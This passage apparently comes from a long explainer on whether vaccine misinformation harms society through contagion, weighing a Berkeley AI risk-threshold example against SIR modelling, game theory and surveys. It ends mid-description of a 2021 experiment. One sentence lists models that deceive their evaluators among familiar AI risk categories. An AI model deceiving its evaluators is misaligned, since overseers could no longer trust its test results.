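# Vaccine misinformation in a pandemic: how harm to individuals becomes harm to society, and how AI risk frameworks should weigh it

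## The claim and the chain of causes behind it

Vaccine misinformation is false or misleading information about vaccines, such as the claim that a childhood shot causes autism or that a COVID-19 vaccine alters a person's DNA. It can also harm people who don't believe it, because vaccination protects others besides the person vaccinated. Someone who refuses a shot because of a false claim may fall ill, and may also infect a neighbour who never heard the claim or didn't believe it. In a pandemic there are many such neighbours, and they all depend on the same hospitals.

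At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds for their most capable models, meaning levels of risk that they would treat as intolerable unless they found a way to reduce them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), by a group at the University of California, Berkeley, then proposed some. Most of the risk categories it considers are familiar, such as weapons, cyber attacks and models that deceive their evaluators, but one of its three case studies is about misinformation. The threshold there covers model outputs that cause "immediate severe harms that can be further exacerbated by accelerated spread", which the paper says "can be regarded as presenting an intolerable risk".

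Raman and colleagues give one example, vaccine misinformation in a pandemic. False information about a vaccine can damage an individual's health. Contagion then produces societal harm, and "a lengthening pandemic" brings secondary harms such as economic losses and strained resources. They cite no study for any of this. The illustration is plausible, but a developer who accepted it might have to keep a model out of health advice altogether, so it is worth checking whether harm does spread this way.

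### The links

The example compresses a causal chain of seven links into one sentence. Each link could fail while the others hold.

| Link | What has to happen | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A person meets the false claim, from a model or elsewhere | Platform data; AI systems as a source and a corrective |
| Belief | The person comes to think it true, or at least to doubt the vaccine | Surveys and experiments |
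| Refusal | The person turns down a shot that he or she would otherwise have taken | Surveys and experiments (intentions); Platform data (actual vaccination) |
| Infection | The person catches the disease, or has it worse, for lack of the vaccine | Models of deaths and hospital bills |
| Infection of others | The person passes it on to people whom a vaccinated person would have spared | Epidemic theory |
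| Strained hospitals and economic loss | The extra cases crowd out other care and cost people work and income | Hospitals, economies and outbreaks |
| A longer pandemic | The outbreak lasts longer than it otherwise would have | Hospitals, economies and outbreaks |

A hypothetical example shows why the order of the links matters. Suppose 10,000 people see a false claim and 1,000 believe it. Most of those 1,000 had already made up their minds about the vaccine, or take it anyway because an employer insists, so only 100 change their decision. Perhaps 20 of the 100 then catch an infection that the vaccine would have prevented. The number of people affected falls at each of these links, so the harm looks small if we count only these individuals. But the 20 can infect others, and the number grows again if each new case leads, on average, to more than one further case (epidemiologists call this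 average the effective reproduction number). The Berkeley example depends on both stages, because the later links can multiply the harm only if enough people get through the early ones.

The sections on AI risk frameworks and on scoring cover how much the harms at the end of this chain should count when someone scores an AI model.

### Where the example comes from

The best-known false claim about a vaccine began on 28 February 1998, when the *Lancet*, a British medical journal, published a paper on 12 children by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. MMR vaccination declined. The journal retracted the paper on 2 February 2010. A year later, in *How the case against the MMR vaccine was fixed* (2011), the journalist Brian Deer showed how the paper had come about and described data that he called bogus. *Report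 says 1998 vaccine-autism study was fraud* (CIDRAP News, 2011) summarizes his findings, including that a solicitor working on a lawsuit against the vaccine's manufacturer had paid Wakefield hundreds of thousands of pounds. The *Lancet* had retracted the paper on narrower grounds, which were how the patients had come to be in the study and the lack of ethical approval. Fiona Godlee, who edited the *BMJ*, complained in remarks carried by PBS that this allowed people who wanted to believe the science still stood to keep believing it.

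In November 2025 the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed to suggest that vaccines may cause autism, as Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) reported. The following summer President Trump, who publicly blamed childhood vaccines for a rise in autism, issued an order changing the childhood vaccine schedule. By then the health secretary's own research had produced no evidence of a link, according to Seitz and Armour's *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (2026). False claims about vaccines can therefore come from official sources as well as from the fringe, and an official web page is not always a reliable standard for judging what is false.

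The claim still affects what parents do. On 20 August 2026 a four-year-old girl died of diphtheria in Palermo, Italy's first reported death from the disease in more than thirty years. According to press reports recounted in *Protecting vaccine confidence* (Tavares, 2026), she and her three siblings were unvaccinated because their parents believed a vaccine had caused autism in a close relative.

Most of the research on this chain of causes comes from COVID-19, especially from 2021, the first full year of vaccination. The disease was the first, second or third leading cause of death in the United States that year, depending on the month. Wealthy countries came to have more doses than people willing to take them, and unvaccinated people kept dying in high numbers. *A Deadly Infodemic* (Gisondi, Barber et al., 2022) attributes this in large part to social media. People who are unvaccinated while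 doses are scarce may simply be waiting for one, so it makes more sense to study the influence of what people had read once anyone can get a dose.

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses "infodemic" for the information side of an outbreak, though a newspaper columnist had used the word as early as 2003. On 15 February 2020, when there were 505 known cases outside China, WHO's Director-General popularized the term in a speech published as *Munich Security Conference* (2020): "we're not just fighting an epidemic; we're fighting an infodemic." WHO's *Infodemic* defines it as "too much information including false or misleading information" during an outbreak, so the term covers true information as well. WHO adds that an infodemic can intensify or lengthen an outbreak when people are unsure how to protect themselves and those around them. This is the last link of the Berkeley chain, and this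 claim also needs evidence.

### Terms

*Misinformation* here means false or misleading information, whatever the intent of the person or system that passes it on. *Disinformation* is false information that someone makes or spreads to deceive. Usage varies, and the US National Academies' review *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) cites a survey of health research that found 75 definitions of misinformation and related terms. Some writers use *misinformation* only for honest mistakes, as Raman and colleagues do in their case study. Gisondi and colleagues take a similar distinction from UNESCO.

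The committee left intent out for two reasons that seem good. Intent belongs to the person making a claim, not to the claim, and it is very hard to establish once many people have repeated the claim. Intent also makes little difference to the chain of causes, because a child whose parent skips a vaccination over a deliberate lie is as exposed to the disease as one whose parent skips it over a chatbot's mistake.

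The committee did include a standard of falsity, under which a claim is misinformation about science if it is "inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time". The words "at the time" matter in a pandemic. Gisondi and colleagues point out that in January 2020 a platform might have flagged the statement that the coronavirus is airborne, but by early 2022 most scientists believed it was, under at least some conditions. The scoping review *Online COVID-19 Misinformation and Infodemic Governance During the Peak Pandemic Period* also excludes personal fears, opinions and experiences unless they contain a checkable claim that is false or misleading, so "I'm scared of this vaccine" is not misinformation, even if it puts many people off getting vaccinated.

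*Vaccine-skeptical content* is a wider category that covers anything that casts doubt on vaccines, including accurate reports that mislead by what they leave out. The term comes from *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024). Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* contrasts a post about microchips in the vaccine with a factual article about a healthy young person who died after a shot. Nothing in the article is false, but a reader may well come away with a false idea of the risk.

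The National Academies give a subtler case, a *Washington Post* headline reporting that vaccinated people now made up a majority of COVID deaths. The headline was correct, so a check that looked only for false statements would miss it, yet it sounds like proof that the vaccine had failed. Suppose that 900,000 of a million people are vaccinated, and that the disease kills 10 in every 10,000 of the unvaccinated and 2 in every 10,000 of the vaccinated. Then 100 unvaccinated people and 180 vaccinated people die. Nearly two thirds of the dead are vaccinated, although the vaccine has cut each person's risk of death by 80 percent.

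WHO's advisers, as cited by Tavares, define *vaccine hesitancy* as delaying or refusing vaccination even though it is available. Someone who wants the shot but can't get to the clinic is therefore not hesitant. Gisondi and colleagues prefer to treat outright refusal as a separate problem with its own causes, and most hesitant people are indeed unsure rather than opposed. Both groups can be infected while they remain unvaccinated.

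*Individual harm* is illness, death or loss suffered by the person who acted on the false claim. *Societal harm* falls on people who did not act on it, through infection, overloaded hospitals, economic loss or damaged institutions. *Secondary harm* results from the outbreak rather than from infection itself, as when a hospital postpones an operation or a shop closes. It can affect anyone, including people who believed the claim, so counting it separately from the other two would count some losses twice.

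The line between individual and societal harm is also less clear than it looks. The girl in Palermo made no decision about vaccines. Her parents acted on the claim, and she died. By the definitions above, her death is a harm to somebody else, even though most people would see it as the result of one family's choice. Tavares adds that an unvaccinated child may pass an infection to infants too young for the vaccine and to people who cannot have it for medical reasons.

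### Reading the numbers

The difference between a percentage point and a percent comes up constantly in this literature. If vaccination coverage falls from 90% to 88%, it falls by two percentage points, or about 2.2 percent of its starting level. The unvaccinated share rises from 10% to 12%, an increase of 20 percent. A writer can make the change look small by citing the first figure or alarming by citing the last. The National Academies report a drop of about this size in real data. Across 166 countries, each extra point on a five-point scale of disinformation was associated with a drop of two percentage points a year in average vaccination rates.

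The other is the counterfactual estimate, which calculates what would have happened had one thing been different, so its result depends on what is changed. The National Academies cite an estimate that higher COVID-19 vaccination rates could have saved between 178,000 and more than 300,000 American lives. That calculation changes how many people took the vaccine without accounting for why the rest had not. Tavares cites a much lower figure for deaths to which misinformation contributed, about 45,000 preventable US deaths in 2021. To get from the first sort of number to the second, a researcher needs an attributable share, the part of vaccine refusal explained by misinformation rather than by distrust, politics or indifference. The two figures come from different calculations, so one can't be read as a fraction of the other.

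A single death can also be preventable in more than one way. Before the girl in Palermo became seriously ill, an emergency department examined her, diagnosed tonsillitis and sent her home. A vaccinated cousin of the same age caught the same infection and had only mild disease, which suggests that vaccination would have saved the girl. A correct diagnosis on the first visit might have saved her too, and investigators are looking into both possibilities. Adding the deaths that could have been prevented by removing misinformation to those that could have been prevented by better care would therefore count some deaths twice.

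### Why no single study can test the whole chain

A randomized trial could test whether misinformation causes illness by showing false claims to one group, keeping them from another, and counting who falls ill. Researchers have run few randomized trials of misinformation, and the National Academies explain that deliberately exposing people to falsehoods is ethically awkward and that a trial usually captures one or two exposures, when the worry is about years of them. Exposures that have no measurable effect individually can still have one together. A trial's average effect can also be near zero even when a small minority changes its behaviour a lot. Existing trials cover only the early links in the chain. Of 64 laboratory trials of health misinformation in one meta-analysis, none directly measured an effect on health behaviour. Because people in one group can infect people in the other, a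 trial of the later links would have to assign whole, fairly isolated communities to be misled during an epidemic, which no ethics board would allow.

Other kinds of evidence cover more people or more of the chain, but prove less. Longitudinal studies follow the same people over time, and some have found that belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories predicted whether people took the vaccine weeks or months later. They can establish which came first, but whatever made people receptive to the theories may also have put them off the vaccine. Correlational studies such as the 166-country comparison cover whole populations but are even more vulnerable to this kind of confounding. A case study like Palermo can trace every step from a belief to a death, but only for one family. Platform data can show what people posted without showing who saw it, and few studies of any type measure harm to groups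 or societies. Researchers therefore have to test each part of the chain separately, with a different method for each, and an estimate for the whole chain is subject to the weaknesses of every part.

The committee reports that researchers tend to find large effects of misinformation on belief and much smaller ones on behaviour. A direct causal link between misinformation and harmful behaviour "has not been definitively established", although the evidence does indicate that misinformation plays a role. The committee also warns that demanding clear proof of direct harm could mean doing too little, while acting on evidence of exposure alone could lead to interventions that are excessive or that backfire.

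The Berkeley threshold applies to outputs "causing" severe harm. If "causing" requires proof that a particular output led to a particular outbreak, almost no output will meet the threshold. The threshold is usable if a reasonable expectation of harm is enough, but applying it then depends largely on how strong each link in the chain of causes is. Raman and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that causation is difficult to establish, but suggest that misinformation might already count as intolerable based on model capability and consequences alone.

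## Epidemic theory: how one refusal harms other people

Nobody can run a trial of the later links in the chain, so epidemiologists calculate them. Most of their calculations start from a model, about a century old, that follows an infection through a population as people catch it, pass it on and recover. The model takes refusals as given, so epidemiologists can use it to calculate how many extra infections follow and who catches them, but not whether a false claim caused the refusals.

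### The SIR model

The susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model puts everybody into one of three groups. Susceptible people can catch the disease, infected people have it and can pass it on, and recovered people are immune. Two numbers set the pace. The first, β, is the number of people an infected person meets each day closely enough to infect them. The second, γ, is the share of infected people who recover each day. If S, I and R are the shares of the population in each group, the daily changes are:

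- change in S = −β × S × I
- change in I = β × S × I − γ × I
- change in R = γ × I

Suppose β is 0.6 and γ is 0.2, so that people stay infectious for five days on average, and that ten people in a town of 100,000 have the disease. If nearly everyone else is susceptible, the ten infect six people on the first day while two of them recover, which leaves 14 infected. Once only half the town is susceptible, half of those contacts are with people who can't catch the disease, so ten infected people infect three others a day. When only a third is susceptible, they infect two a day, which replaces the two who recover, and the epidemic stops growing.

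Over five days, an infected person in a town where everyone is susceptible would infect 0.6 × 5 = 3 others. This is the basic reproduction number, R0, which equals β/γ (its R is not the R for recovered). *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* (Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) stresses that R0 depends on how people live and how often they meet, as well as on the virus. Early estimates for the coronavirus in different countries ranged from 2.0 to 6.5.

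The effective reproduction number is R0 multiplied by the susceptible share. Above one, cases grow, and below one they decline.

### Critical coverage

Vaccination takes people out of the susceptible group without their having to fall ill first. Let v be the share of people who have had the vaccine and e the share of those whom it fully protects from infection. The susceptible share at the start is then 1 − e × v, and the effective reproduction number is R0 × (1 − e × v). Setting this equal to one and solving for v gives the critical coverage:

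v = (1 − 1/R0) / e

With R0 = 3 and e = 0.8, critical coverage is 0.667/0.8, or about 83%. Fine, Eames and Heymann give the same formula in *Herd Immunity* (2011) and point out that if e is less than 1 − 1/R0, even vaccinating everyone would not stop the disease.

The e in this formula measures protection against catching the infection and passing it on. Protection against severe illness is separate and often much higher. Fine and colleagues note that a vaccine would protect only the person who took it if it kept people out of hospital but did not reduce infection or infectiousness. Refusing such a vaccine could not harm others by contagion, though the refuser might still occupy a hospital bed that someone else needed.

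Vaccines often protect other people in practice. The conjugate vaccines against pneumococcus and *Haemophilus*, bacteria that cause meningitis and pneumonia, also stop people from carrying the bacteria in the nose. According to Fine and colleagues, age groups too old to have had these vaccines accounted for one third to two thirds of the total fall in disease after the vaccines arrived in some populations.

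### A worked example

Suppose again that R0 = 3 and e = 0.8, in a town of 100,000 where nobody has had the disease. At first, 70% of people plan to take the vaccine. Then a false claim leads 6,000 of them to refuse, so coverage is 64%. This raises the effective reproduction number at the start of the epidemic from 3 × (1 − 0.56) = 1.32 to 3 × (1 − 0.512) = 1.46.

To find how many people catch the disease in the end, divide the first SIR equation by the third. For each small addition to the recovered group, the susceptible group shrinks by R0 times its current size. If Z is the share of the population infected over the whole epidemic and S₀ the share susceptible at the start, it follows that

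Z = S₀ × (1 − exp(−R0 × Z))

Vegvari and colleagues give this "final size equation" for a population with no immunity, where an R0 of 2 leads to infection in about 80% of people. Z appears on both sides, so the easiest way to solve it is by trial and error. Z is 19.5% at 70% coverage and 27.3% at 64%, so a fall of six percentage points in coverage adds almost eight points to the share of the town that catches the disease.

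| Group | People | Infections at 70% coverage | Infections at 64% coverage | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refusers | 6,000 | 530 | 3,350 | 2,820 |
| Already unvaccinated | 30,000 | 13,260 | 16,760 | 3,500 |
| Still vaccinated | 64,000 | 5,660 | 7,150 | 1,490 |
| Whole town | 100,000 | 19,450 | 27,260 | 7,810 |

Refusers get 36% of the added infections and other people get 64%, or about 1.8 for each one among the refusers. A refuser's own chance of infection still rises far more, from about 9% to 56%, while a vaccinated neighbour's rises from about 9% to 11%. Other people get most of the added infections because there are so many of them.

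Most of the harm to others falls on people who were already unvaccinated, and how much of it counts as societal harm depends on why they were unvaccinated. If they are infants and people who can't have the vaccine for medical reasons, all of their added infections count. But if they had refused earlier because of the same false claim, only the 1,490 infections among vaccinated people, 19% of the total, fall on people who did not act on that claim.

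The split depends little on how the vaccine works. The example assumes that it protects 80% of recipients completely and the rest not at all. If it instead cut each recipient's risk from each exposure by 80%, which is closer to how some vaccines work, the epidemics would be larger (27.5% and 36.6% of the town), but the refusers' share of the added infections would be almost the same, at 34%. The example also assumes that everyone mixes at random, that nobody becomes more careful as cases rise and that immunity lasts. These assumptions are harder to defend.

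### What changes the multiplier

The figure of 1.8 is specific to this example. The next table applies the same equation to other cases. In each case, coverage falls by six points in a town of 100,000 with no earlier infections.

| Situation | R0 | e | Coverage | Effective reproduction number | Added infections | Added infections of others per added infection of a refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
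| Worked example | 3 | 0.8 | 70% to 64% | 1.32 to 1.46 | 7,810 | 1.8 |
| Coverage starts at the critical level | 3 | 0.8 | 83.3% to 77.3% | 1.00 to 1.14 | 9,180 | 5.4 |
| Vaccine barely blocks infection | 3 | 0.2 | 70% to 64% | 2.58 to 2.62 | 1,440 | 0.3 |
| More contagious virus | 6 | 0.8 | 80% to 74% | 2.16 to 2.45 | 6,060 | 0.4 |
| The same virus, with restrictions that halve its spread | 3 | 0.8 | 80% to 74% | 1.08 to 1.22 | 8,760 | 3.7 |
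| Very contagious virus, weaker vaccine | 10 | 0.4 | 70% to 64% | 7.20 to 7.44 | 2,410 | under 0.01 |

Refusal does the most harm to others when the effective reproduction number is close to one. The immunity of a few thousand people then determines whether most chains of infection die out, so losing it infects people who would otherwise never have been exposed to the virus. In the bottom row, almost everyone without protection catches the disease whether or not the 6,000 get vaccinated, so those who refuse harm themselves.

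I find the two middle rows for the more contagious virus the most surprising. Restrictions make both epidemics much smaller, but the same 6,000 refusals add more infections, because restrictions lower the reproduction number to the range where each person's immunity makes more difference to the spread. Vaccine refusal therefore adds more infections in a society that is working hard to contain a virus than in one that has let it spread.

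If coverage stays above the critical level, refusal makes the chains of infection that follow imported cases longer but does not cause an epidemic. In the example town, a fall in coverage from 95% to 89% would raise the average chain from about four cases to about seven.

These figures all assume that refusers are scattered evenly. In practice they tend to live near one another, send their children to the same schools and belong to the same churches, so average coverage can be high even when one neighbourhood is far below the critical level. Measles simulations in *Characterizing the impact of spatial clustering of susceptibility for measles elimination* held coverage at 95% and varied only the clustering. The probability that an imported case would start an outbreak was zero with no clustering, 7% with medium clustering and 23% with high clustering. *Estimating the risk and spatial spread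 of measles*, a study of a Dutch outbreak in 2013 and 2014, also cites clustering to explain real outbreaks in countries where more than 95% of people have had at least one dose.

Other departures from random mixing lower the level of immunity a population needs. The most sociable people tend to catch a disease first, and their immunity then slows its spread more than the average person's would. Vegvari and colleagues cite a simple model in which differences in age and social contact lower the share of people who must be immune to COVID-19 to 43%, almost a third less than in a uniform population. Fine and colleagues advise health officials to be wary of target thresholds and to aim for 100% vaccination coverage, knowing that they won't reach it.

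### COVID-19 before and after Omicron

The Omicron variant, which emerged in late 2021, spread more easily than its predecessor Delta and infected many more vaccinated people. Bubar, Middleton and colleagues (2022) modelled both variants in *SARS-CoV-2 transmission and impacts of unvaccinated-only screening*. For Delta they assumed that vaccination cut a person's chance of infection by 65% and, if they were infected anyway, their chance of passing the virus on by 35%. A vaccinated person then contributes 0.35 × 0.65, or 23%, as much to the spread as an unvaccinated one, so e is about 0.77. For Omicron they assumed reductions of 35% and 5%, so e is about 0.38.

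If precautions hold the reproduction number at 4 in a population with no immunity, the formula gives a critical coverage of 97% for Delta and 196% for Omicron, which means no level of coverage would be enough for Omicron. When Bubar and colleagues assumed that 35% of people had already been infected, the required coverage for Delta fell to 87%. Under their Omicron assumptions, vaccination alone could not reach the threshold.

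They also examined who was infecting others. In a population with 58% coverage, the unvaccinated 42% had 59% of the Delta infections and 89% of the hospital admissions. Once coverage reached about 80% for Delta or 55% for Omicron, vaccinated people caused most of the spread, simply because there were more of them. *Germany’s fourth COVID-19 wave was mainly driven by the unvaccinated* similarly finds that the unvaccinated minority caused most new cases unless the vaccine's efficacy against infection was below 22% on optimistic assumptions, or 41% on pessimistic ones.

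The best-known model of this kind provoked a long argument. In *Impact of population mixing between vaccinated and unvaccinated subpopulations*, Fisman, Amoako and Tuite (2022) split the SIR model into two groups and varied how much they mixed. They assumed that 80% of people were vaccinated, that R0 was 6, that the vaccine fully and permanently protected 80% of recipients, and that 20% of the unvaccinated were already immune. With random mixing, 15% of vaccinated and 62% of unvaccinated people caught the virus. When people mixed almost entirely within their own group, the figures were 10% and 79%. Separation thus shifted infections from the vaccinated to the unvaccinated, while the total hardly changed.

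Fisman and colleagues based their argument for vaccine mandates on an index, ψ, which is the share of vaccinated people's infections that came from unvaccinated contacts, divided by the share of their contacts who were unvaccinated. If unvaccinated people make up a tenth of the contacts but account for half of the infections, ψ is 5. The index was always above one, and they concluded that refusing vaccination could not count as a purely personal risk.

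In critical letters that the Canadian Medical Association Journal published alongside the paper, several correspondents objected that protection against Omicron infection was much lower than 80% and soon wore off, and that far more than 20% of unvaccinated people had already had the virus. One letter argued that if nearly everyone catches COVID-19 eventually, it makes no difference whom they catch it from. Others criticized ψ, or warned that the paper would stigmatize minorities with good historical reasons for distrust. Fisman and colleagues replied that their findings held across a wide range of assumed efficacy, and accepted that leaving out waning immunity was a limitation. *A comparative study of compartmental models for COVID-19 transmission in Ontario, Canada* adds that Fisman and colleagues took their parameters mostly from other literature and did not calibrate the model to data.

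Fisman, Amoako and colleagues (2024) answered the point about waning with a new model in *Impact of immune evasion, waning and boosting on dynamics of population mixing*. The model assumed an R0 of 10, initial efficacy of 40%, immunity that wears off, and yearly boosters. Over ten years, unvaccinated people had 3.8 times the infection risk of vaccinated people, and ψ was 2.14. In *Correction* (2025), they fixed the definition of ψ and added competing interests that the publisher had omitted, including Fisman's service on vaccine makers' advisory boards. They also reran the model with vaccine immunity fading faster than immunity from infection, and the conclusions did not change.

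But ψ is a poor guide to how much harm refusal does. It measures how risky each remaining contact is, so it rises as the two groups separate, even though fewer vaccinated people then fall ill. The relevant measure for the Berkeley example is how many infections would disappear if the refusers took the vaccine, and here the correspondent who expected nearly universal infection has a point. In a single Omicron-like wave (the last row of the table above), the refusals add almost nothing to other people's infections. Fisman and colleagues could reply that people catch COVID-19 repeatedly, so a vaccine that makes infections less frequent still prevents some infections in others.

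For COVID-19, the case that refusing vaccination greatly harmed others through contagion is strongest before Omicron, in places where restrictions and existing immunity were already holding the reproduction number near one. The case is much weaker after Omicron, although severe illness among people who refused could still fill hospitals.

### Does lower coverage make an epidemic longer?

In the basic SIR model, more vaccine refusal usually makes an outbreak shorter, although Raman and colleagues write of "a lengthening pandemic". In the worked example, early cases double every 11 days at 70% coverage and every seven and a half days at 64%. Cases also fall faster at 64%, because the larger wave leaves fewer people susceptible. Near the end, they halve every ten days, compared with every 13 days at 70% coverage.

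DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the amplification of epidemic spread by individuals exposed to misinformation*, found the same pattern in a simple version of their model. When half the population had three times the usual transmission rate, the epidemic peaked on day 22 instead of day 60, and another 29.3% of the population caught the disease.

The exception is a fall in coverage that takes a population below the critical level. Just below that level, an epidemic that would not otherwise have happened begins and spreads slowly. Further falls in coverage make it larger and faster.

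A real pandemic can last longer than one in the basic model, which leaves out waning immunity and new variants that evade immunity. Both make people susceptible again. In the ten-year model by Fisman and colleagues, one large wave in the first six months is followed by permanent circulation. Vaccination coverage affects how many people are ill at any time, but the disease persists at every level of coverage they consider. More infections also give a virus more chances to mutate, though none of these models includes that effect.

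Refusal can prolong a crisis more directly through restrictions. Restrictions slow a wave and make it last longer, and a government that won't lift them until hospitals are safe may have to keep them longer if fewer people are vaccinated. Lost income and postponed operations would then last longer too, even if the virus would have spread through the population quickly without restrictions. The claim that refusal lengthens a crisis therefore depends on how governments respond, and only hospital and economic records can show whether they responded this way.

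### Free riders

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed number of refusals. Game theorists try to explain that number, starting from the observation that people who skip a vaccine can benefit from everyone else's immunity.

For someone who cares only about their own health, the choice depends on r, the harm they expect from the vaccine divided by the harm they expect from the disease. Vaccination is worth it if r is less than e times their chance of catching the disease without it. In the example town, that chance is 44% at 70% coverage, so the vaccine is worth taking if r is below 0.35. At 64% coverage, the chance is 56% and the limit is 0.45. At critical coverage, the chance is zero, so expecting any harm from the vaccine is reason enough to skip it.

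Bauch, Galvani and Earn (2003) found that voluntary vaccination was unlikely to reach the level best for the group, and that the shortfall would substantially increase expected deaths after an attack. In *Vaccination and the theory of games*, Bauch and Earn (2004) concluded that self-interest might prevent a disease from being eradicated.

A false claim about side effects raises r. If everyone in the town holds the same view and r rises from 0.35 to 0.45, coverage settles at 64% instead of 70%. It falls no further because the growing risk of infection makes the vaccine attractive again. In theory, this feedback limits the effect of misinformation, but the limit may be weak. Bauch and Earn found that a rise in perceived risk reduces uptake more for diseases that spread more easily, and that coverage is relatively hard to restore after a scare, even once fear has greatly declined.

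Parents don't seem to be this selfish. In *Nash versus Kant*, De Donder, Llavador and colleagues (2024) used surveys on measles vaccination in six countries to compare two kinds of parent. The first takes everyone else's decision as fixed and asks what is best for their own child. The second asks what would happen if everybody changed their behaviour in the same way. The second kind fitted actual vaccination better in all six countries. In a further survey in France and the United States, many parents gave herd immunity as a reason to vaccinate.

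They also describe an earlier study of influenza vaccination by Shim and colleagues, which estimated that coverage would be 27% if people were purely selfish, 34% with the altruism they actually showed, and 46% at the social optimum. People in that study overestimated their risk of infection, which raised coverage, so mistaken beliefs can lead people to vaccinate as well as to refuse.

Free riding also differs from being misled. A free rider may understand the vaccine and count on other people to take it, whereas a parent who believes that it causes autism would refuse even if nobody else were vaccinated. Both may occur in the same scare. Fine and colleagues observe that measles and pertussis coverage fell after media scares in countries where the diseases had become rare, which is when parents have least to fear from refusing. Attributing the whole fall to misinformation would overstate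 its effect.

### When beliefs spread with the disease

People also copy one another. In *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold*, Bauch and Bhattacharyya (2012) built a model that combined free riding with social learning and tested it on the British scares over the whole-cell pertussis and MMR vaccines. The model fitted the vaccine coverage data from both scares. However, the rise and fall of perceived risk was an input to the model, so the good fit shows how a scare may play out once people are afraid, but not how much of the fear came from false claims.

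The results depend on how people copy each other. Earlier models had suggested that imitation does no better than self-interest and may do worse. In *Open-minded imitation can achieve near-optimal vaccination coverage*, Xin, Gerberry and Just (2018) traced this to the standard formula for the probability that someone switches to another person's choice, and showed that a different kind of imitation could bring coverage close to the best level for society. In *Social imitation dynamics of vaccination driven by vaccine effectiveness and beliefs*, Fu, Zhuo and Chen (2025) modelled people with either vaccine-averse or neutral beliefs, which may be fixed or change along with behaviour and the disease.

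DeVerna and colleagues based their model on real data about who shares misinformation. They located about two million American Twitter users who had posted about COVID-19 vaccines in 2021, and classed those who had shared a link to a low-credibility news source as misinformed. In the simulation, other users became misinformed once enough of the people they retweeted were misinformed. The researchers then placed the misinformed in a network of about 20 million simulated people, built from voting records and mobile phone data, and modelled how a virus would spread through it.

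In the model's worst case, a person became misinformed after one misinformed contact, compared with 20 in the best case. Infections peaked about two weeks earlier and six times as high in the worst case as in the best, and an additional 14% of the population caught the disease, equivalent to nearly 47 million Americans.

DeVerna and colleagues present this as a bound on the harm, but it is a very loose one. They assume that exposure causes risky behaviour, the link that most needs evidence. They also set the probability of transmission per contact at 1 for misinformed people, which means that every contact with an infected person infects them. No known respiratory virus is that infectious. For everybody else they set the probability at 0.01. With 25 contacts a day and five days of infection, this gives a reproduction number of about 1.25 for the well-informed, near the level where refusal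 does the most damage to others.

The model also doesn't isolate the effect of vaccine refusal, since its misinformed people reject masks and distancing too. They never change their minds when their neighbours fall ill. DeVerna and colleagues suggest adding that feedback in future work, which could considerably reduce the extra harm in the model.

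## Surveys and experiments: what exposure does to belief and intention

DeVerna and colleagues had to assume that exposure to misinformation changes what people do. Researchers can test part of that assumption by asking people what they believe, or by showing them a false claim and asking whether they still plan to take the vaccine. Almost all of these studies measure only what people say.

### Few firm believers, many unsure

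In May 2026 KFF, a US health policy research organization, asked a representative sample of 2,480 adults about four false claims. For each claim, it first asked whether they had heard or read it, and then whether they thought it was definitely true, probably true, probably false or definitely false. The table gives the answers, published that June (KFF, 2026), as percentages of all adults, with a margin of error of plus or minus three percentage points.

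| False claim | Had heard it | Definitely true | Probably true | Probably false | Definitely false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMR vaccines "have been proven to cause autism in children" | 66 | 4 | 22 | 39 | 33 |
| The measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles | 29 | 3 | 14 | 38 | 44 |
| COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus | 46 | 8 | 19 | 34 | 39 |
| mRNA vaccines can change your DNA | 36 | 4 | 20 | 43 | 31 |

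Few adults firmly believe these claims. At least half gave one of the two "probably" answers to each claim, and KFF calls these people the "malleable middle". Across all four claims, about 8% called every one at least probably true, 55% called every one at least probably false, and 31% gave a mixture of answers, at least half of them "probably". In *Americans May Be Smarter About Vaccines Than You Think*, KFF's president, Altman (2026), argues that people who amplify myths probably do more harm by spreading confusion than by spreading the myths themselves.

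Some people in the middle may be more uninterested than unsure. The questionnaire had no "don't know" option, and 64% of adults had never heard the claim that mRNA vaccines can change DNA, yet only 3% declined to say whether it was true. Many of the "probably" answers must have been guesses. People who guessed may be easy to persuade, as KFF's label suggests, or may never have had a reason to care.

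The word "proven" in the autism question also matters, because a mother who suspects that the MMR vaccine causes autism but knows that nobody has proved it should answer "false". The 26% who answered "true" may therefore understate how many people have this suspicion. Results from other surveys vary too much for any single figure to represent the share of people who believe vaccine misinformation. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *The Prevalence, Features, Influencing Factors, and Solutions for COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, reviewed 102 studies and found that the prevalence of misinformation in surveys of the general population ranged from 2.5% to 55.4%.

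Trends within one poll series are more informative because the wording stays the same. According to KFF, the share of adults who thought it at least probably true that COVID-19 vaccines had killed more people than the virus rose from 20% in June 2023 to 27% in May 2026. Belief in the DNA claim fell from 30% to 24% in about a year, as fewer people reported hearing it. Belief in the autism claim has hardly changed since 2023.

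None of this shows what caused the beliefs. Adults who look for health information on social media at least weekly are more than twice as likely as those who never do so to lean towards the autism claim (37% against 16%). The relationship holds after KFF adjusts for age, race and ethnicity, education and party. But people may go to social media because they already distrust doctors. To test whether exposure causes the belief, researchers have to assign who sees what.

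### What a single exposure does

Only 11 of the 102 studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed were experiments. The best known dates from September 2020, three months before the first COVID-19 vaccinations outside clinical trials. For *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent*, Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues (2021) recruited about 4,000 adults in the UK and as many in the United States. They asked participants whether they would take a COVID-19 vaccine to protect themselves, and whether they would take one to protect family, friends and others at risk. Three quarters of the sample then saw five pieces of misinformation that had recently circulated on social media, while the rest saw five factual posts about the vaccines. Everyone then answered the questions again.

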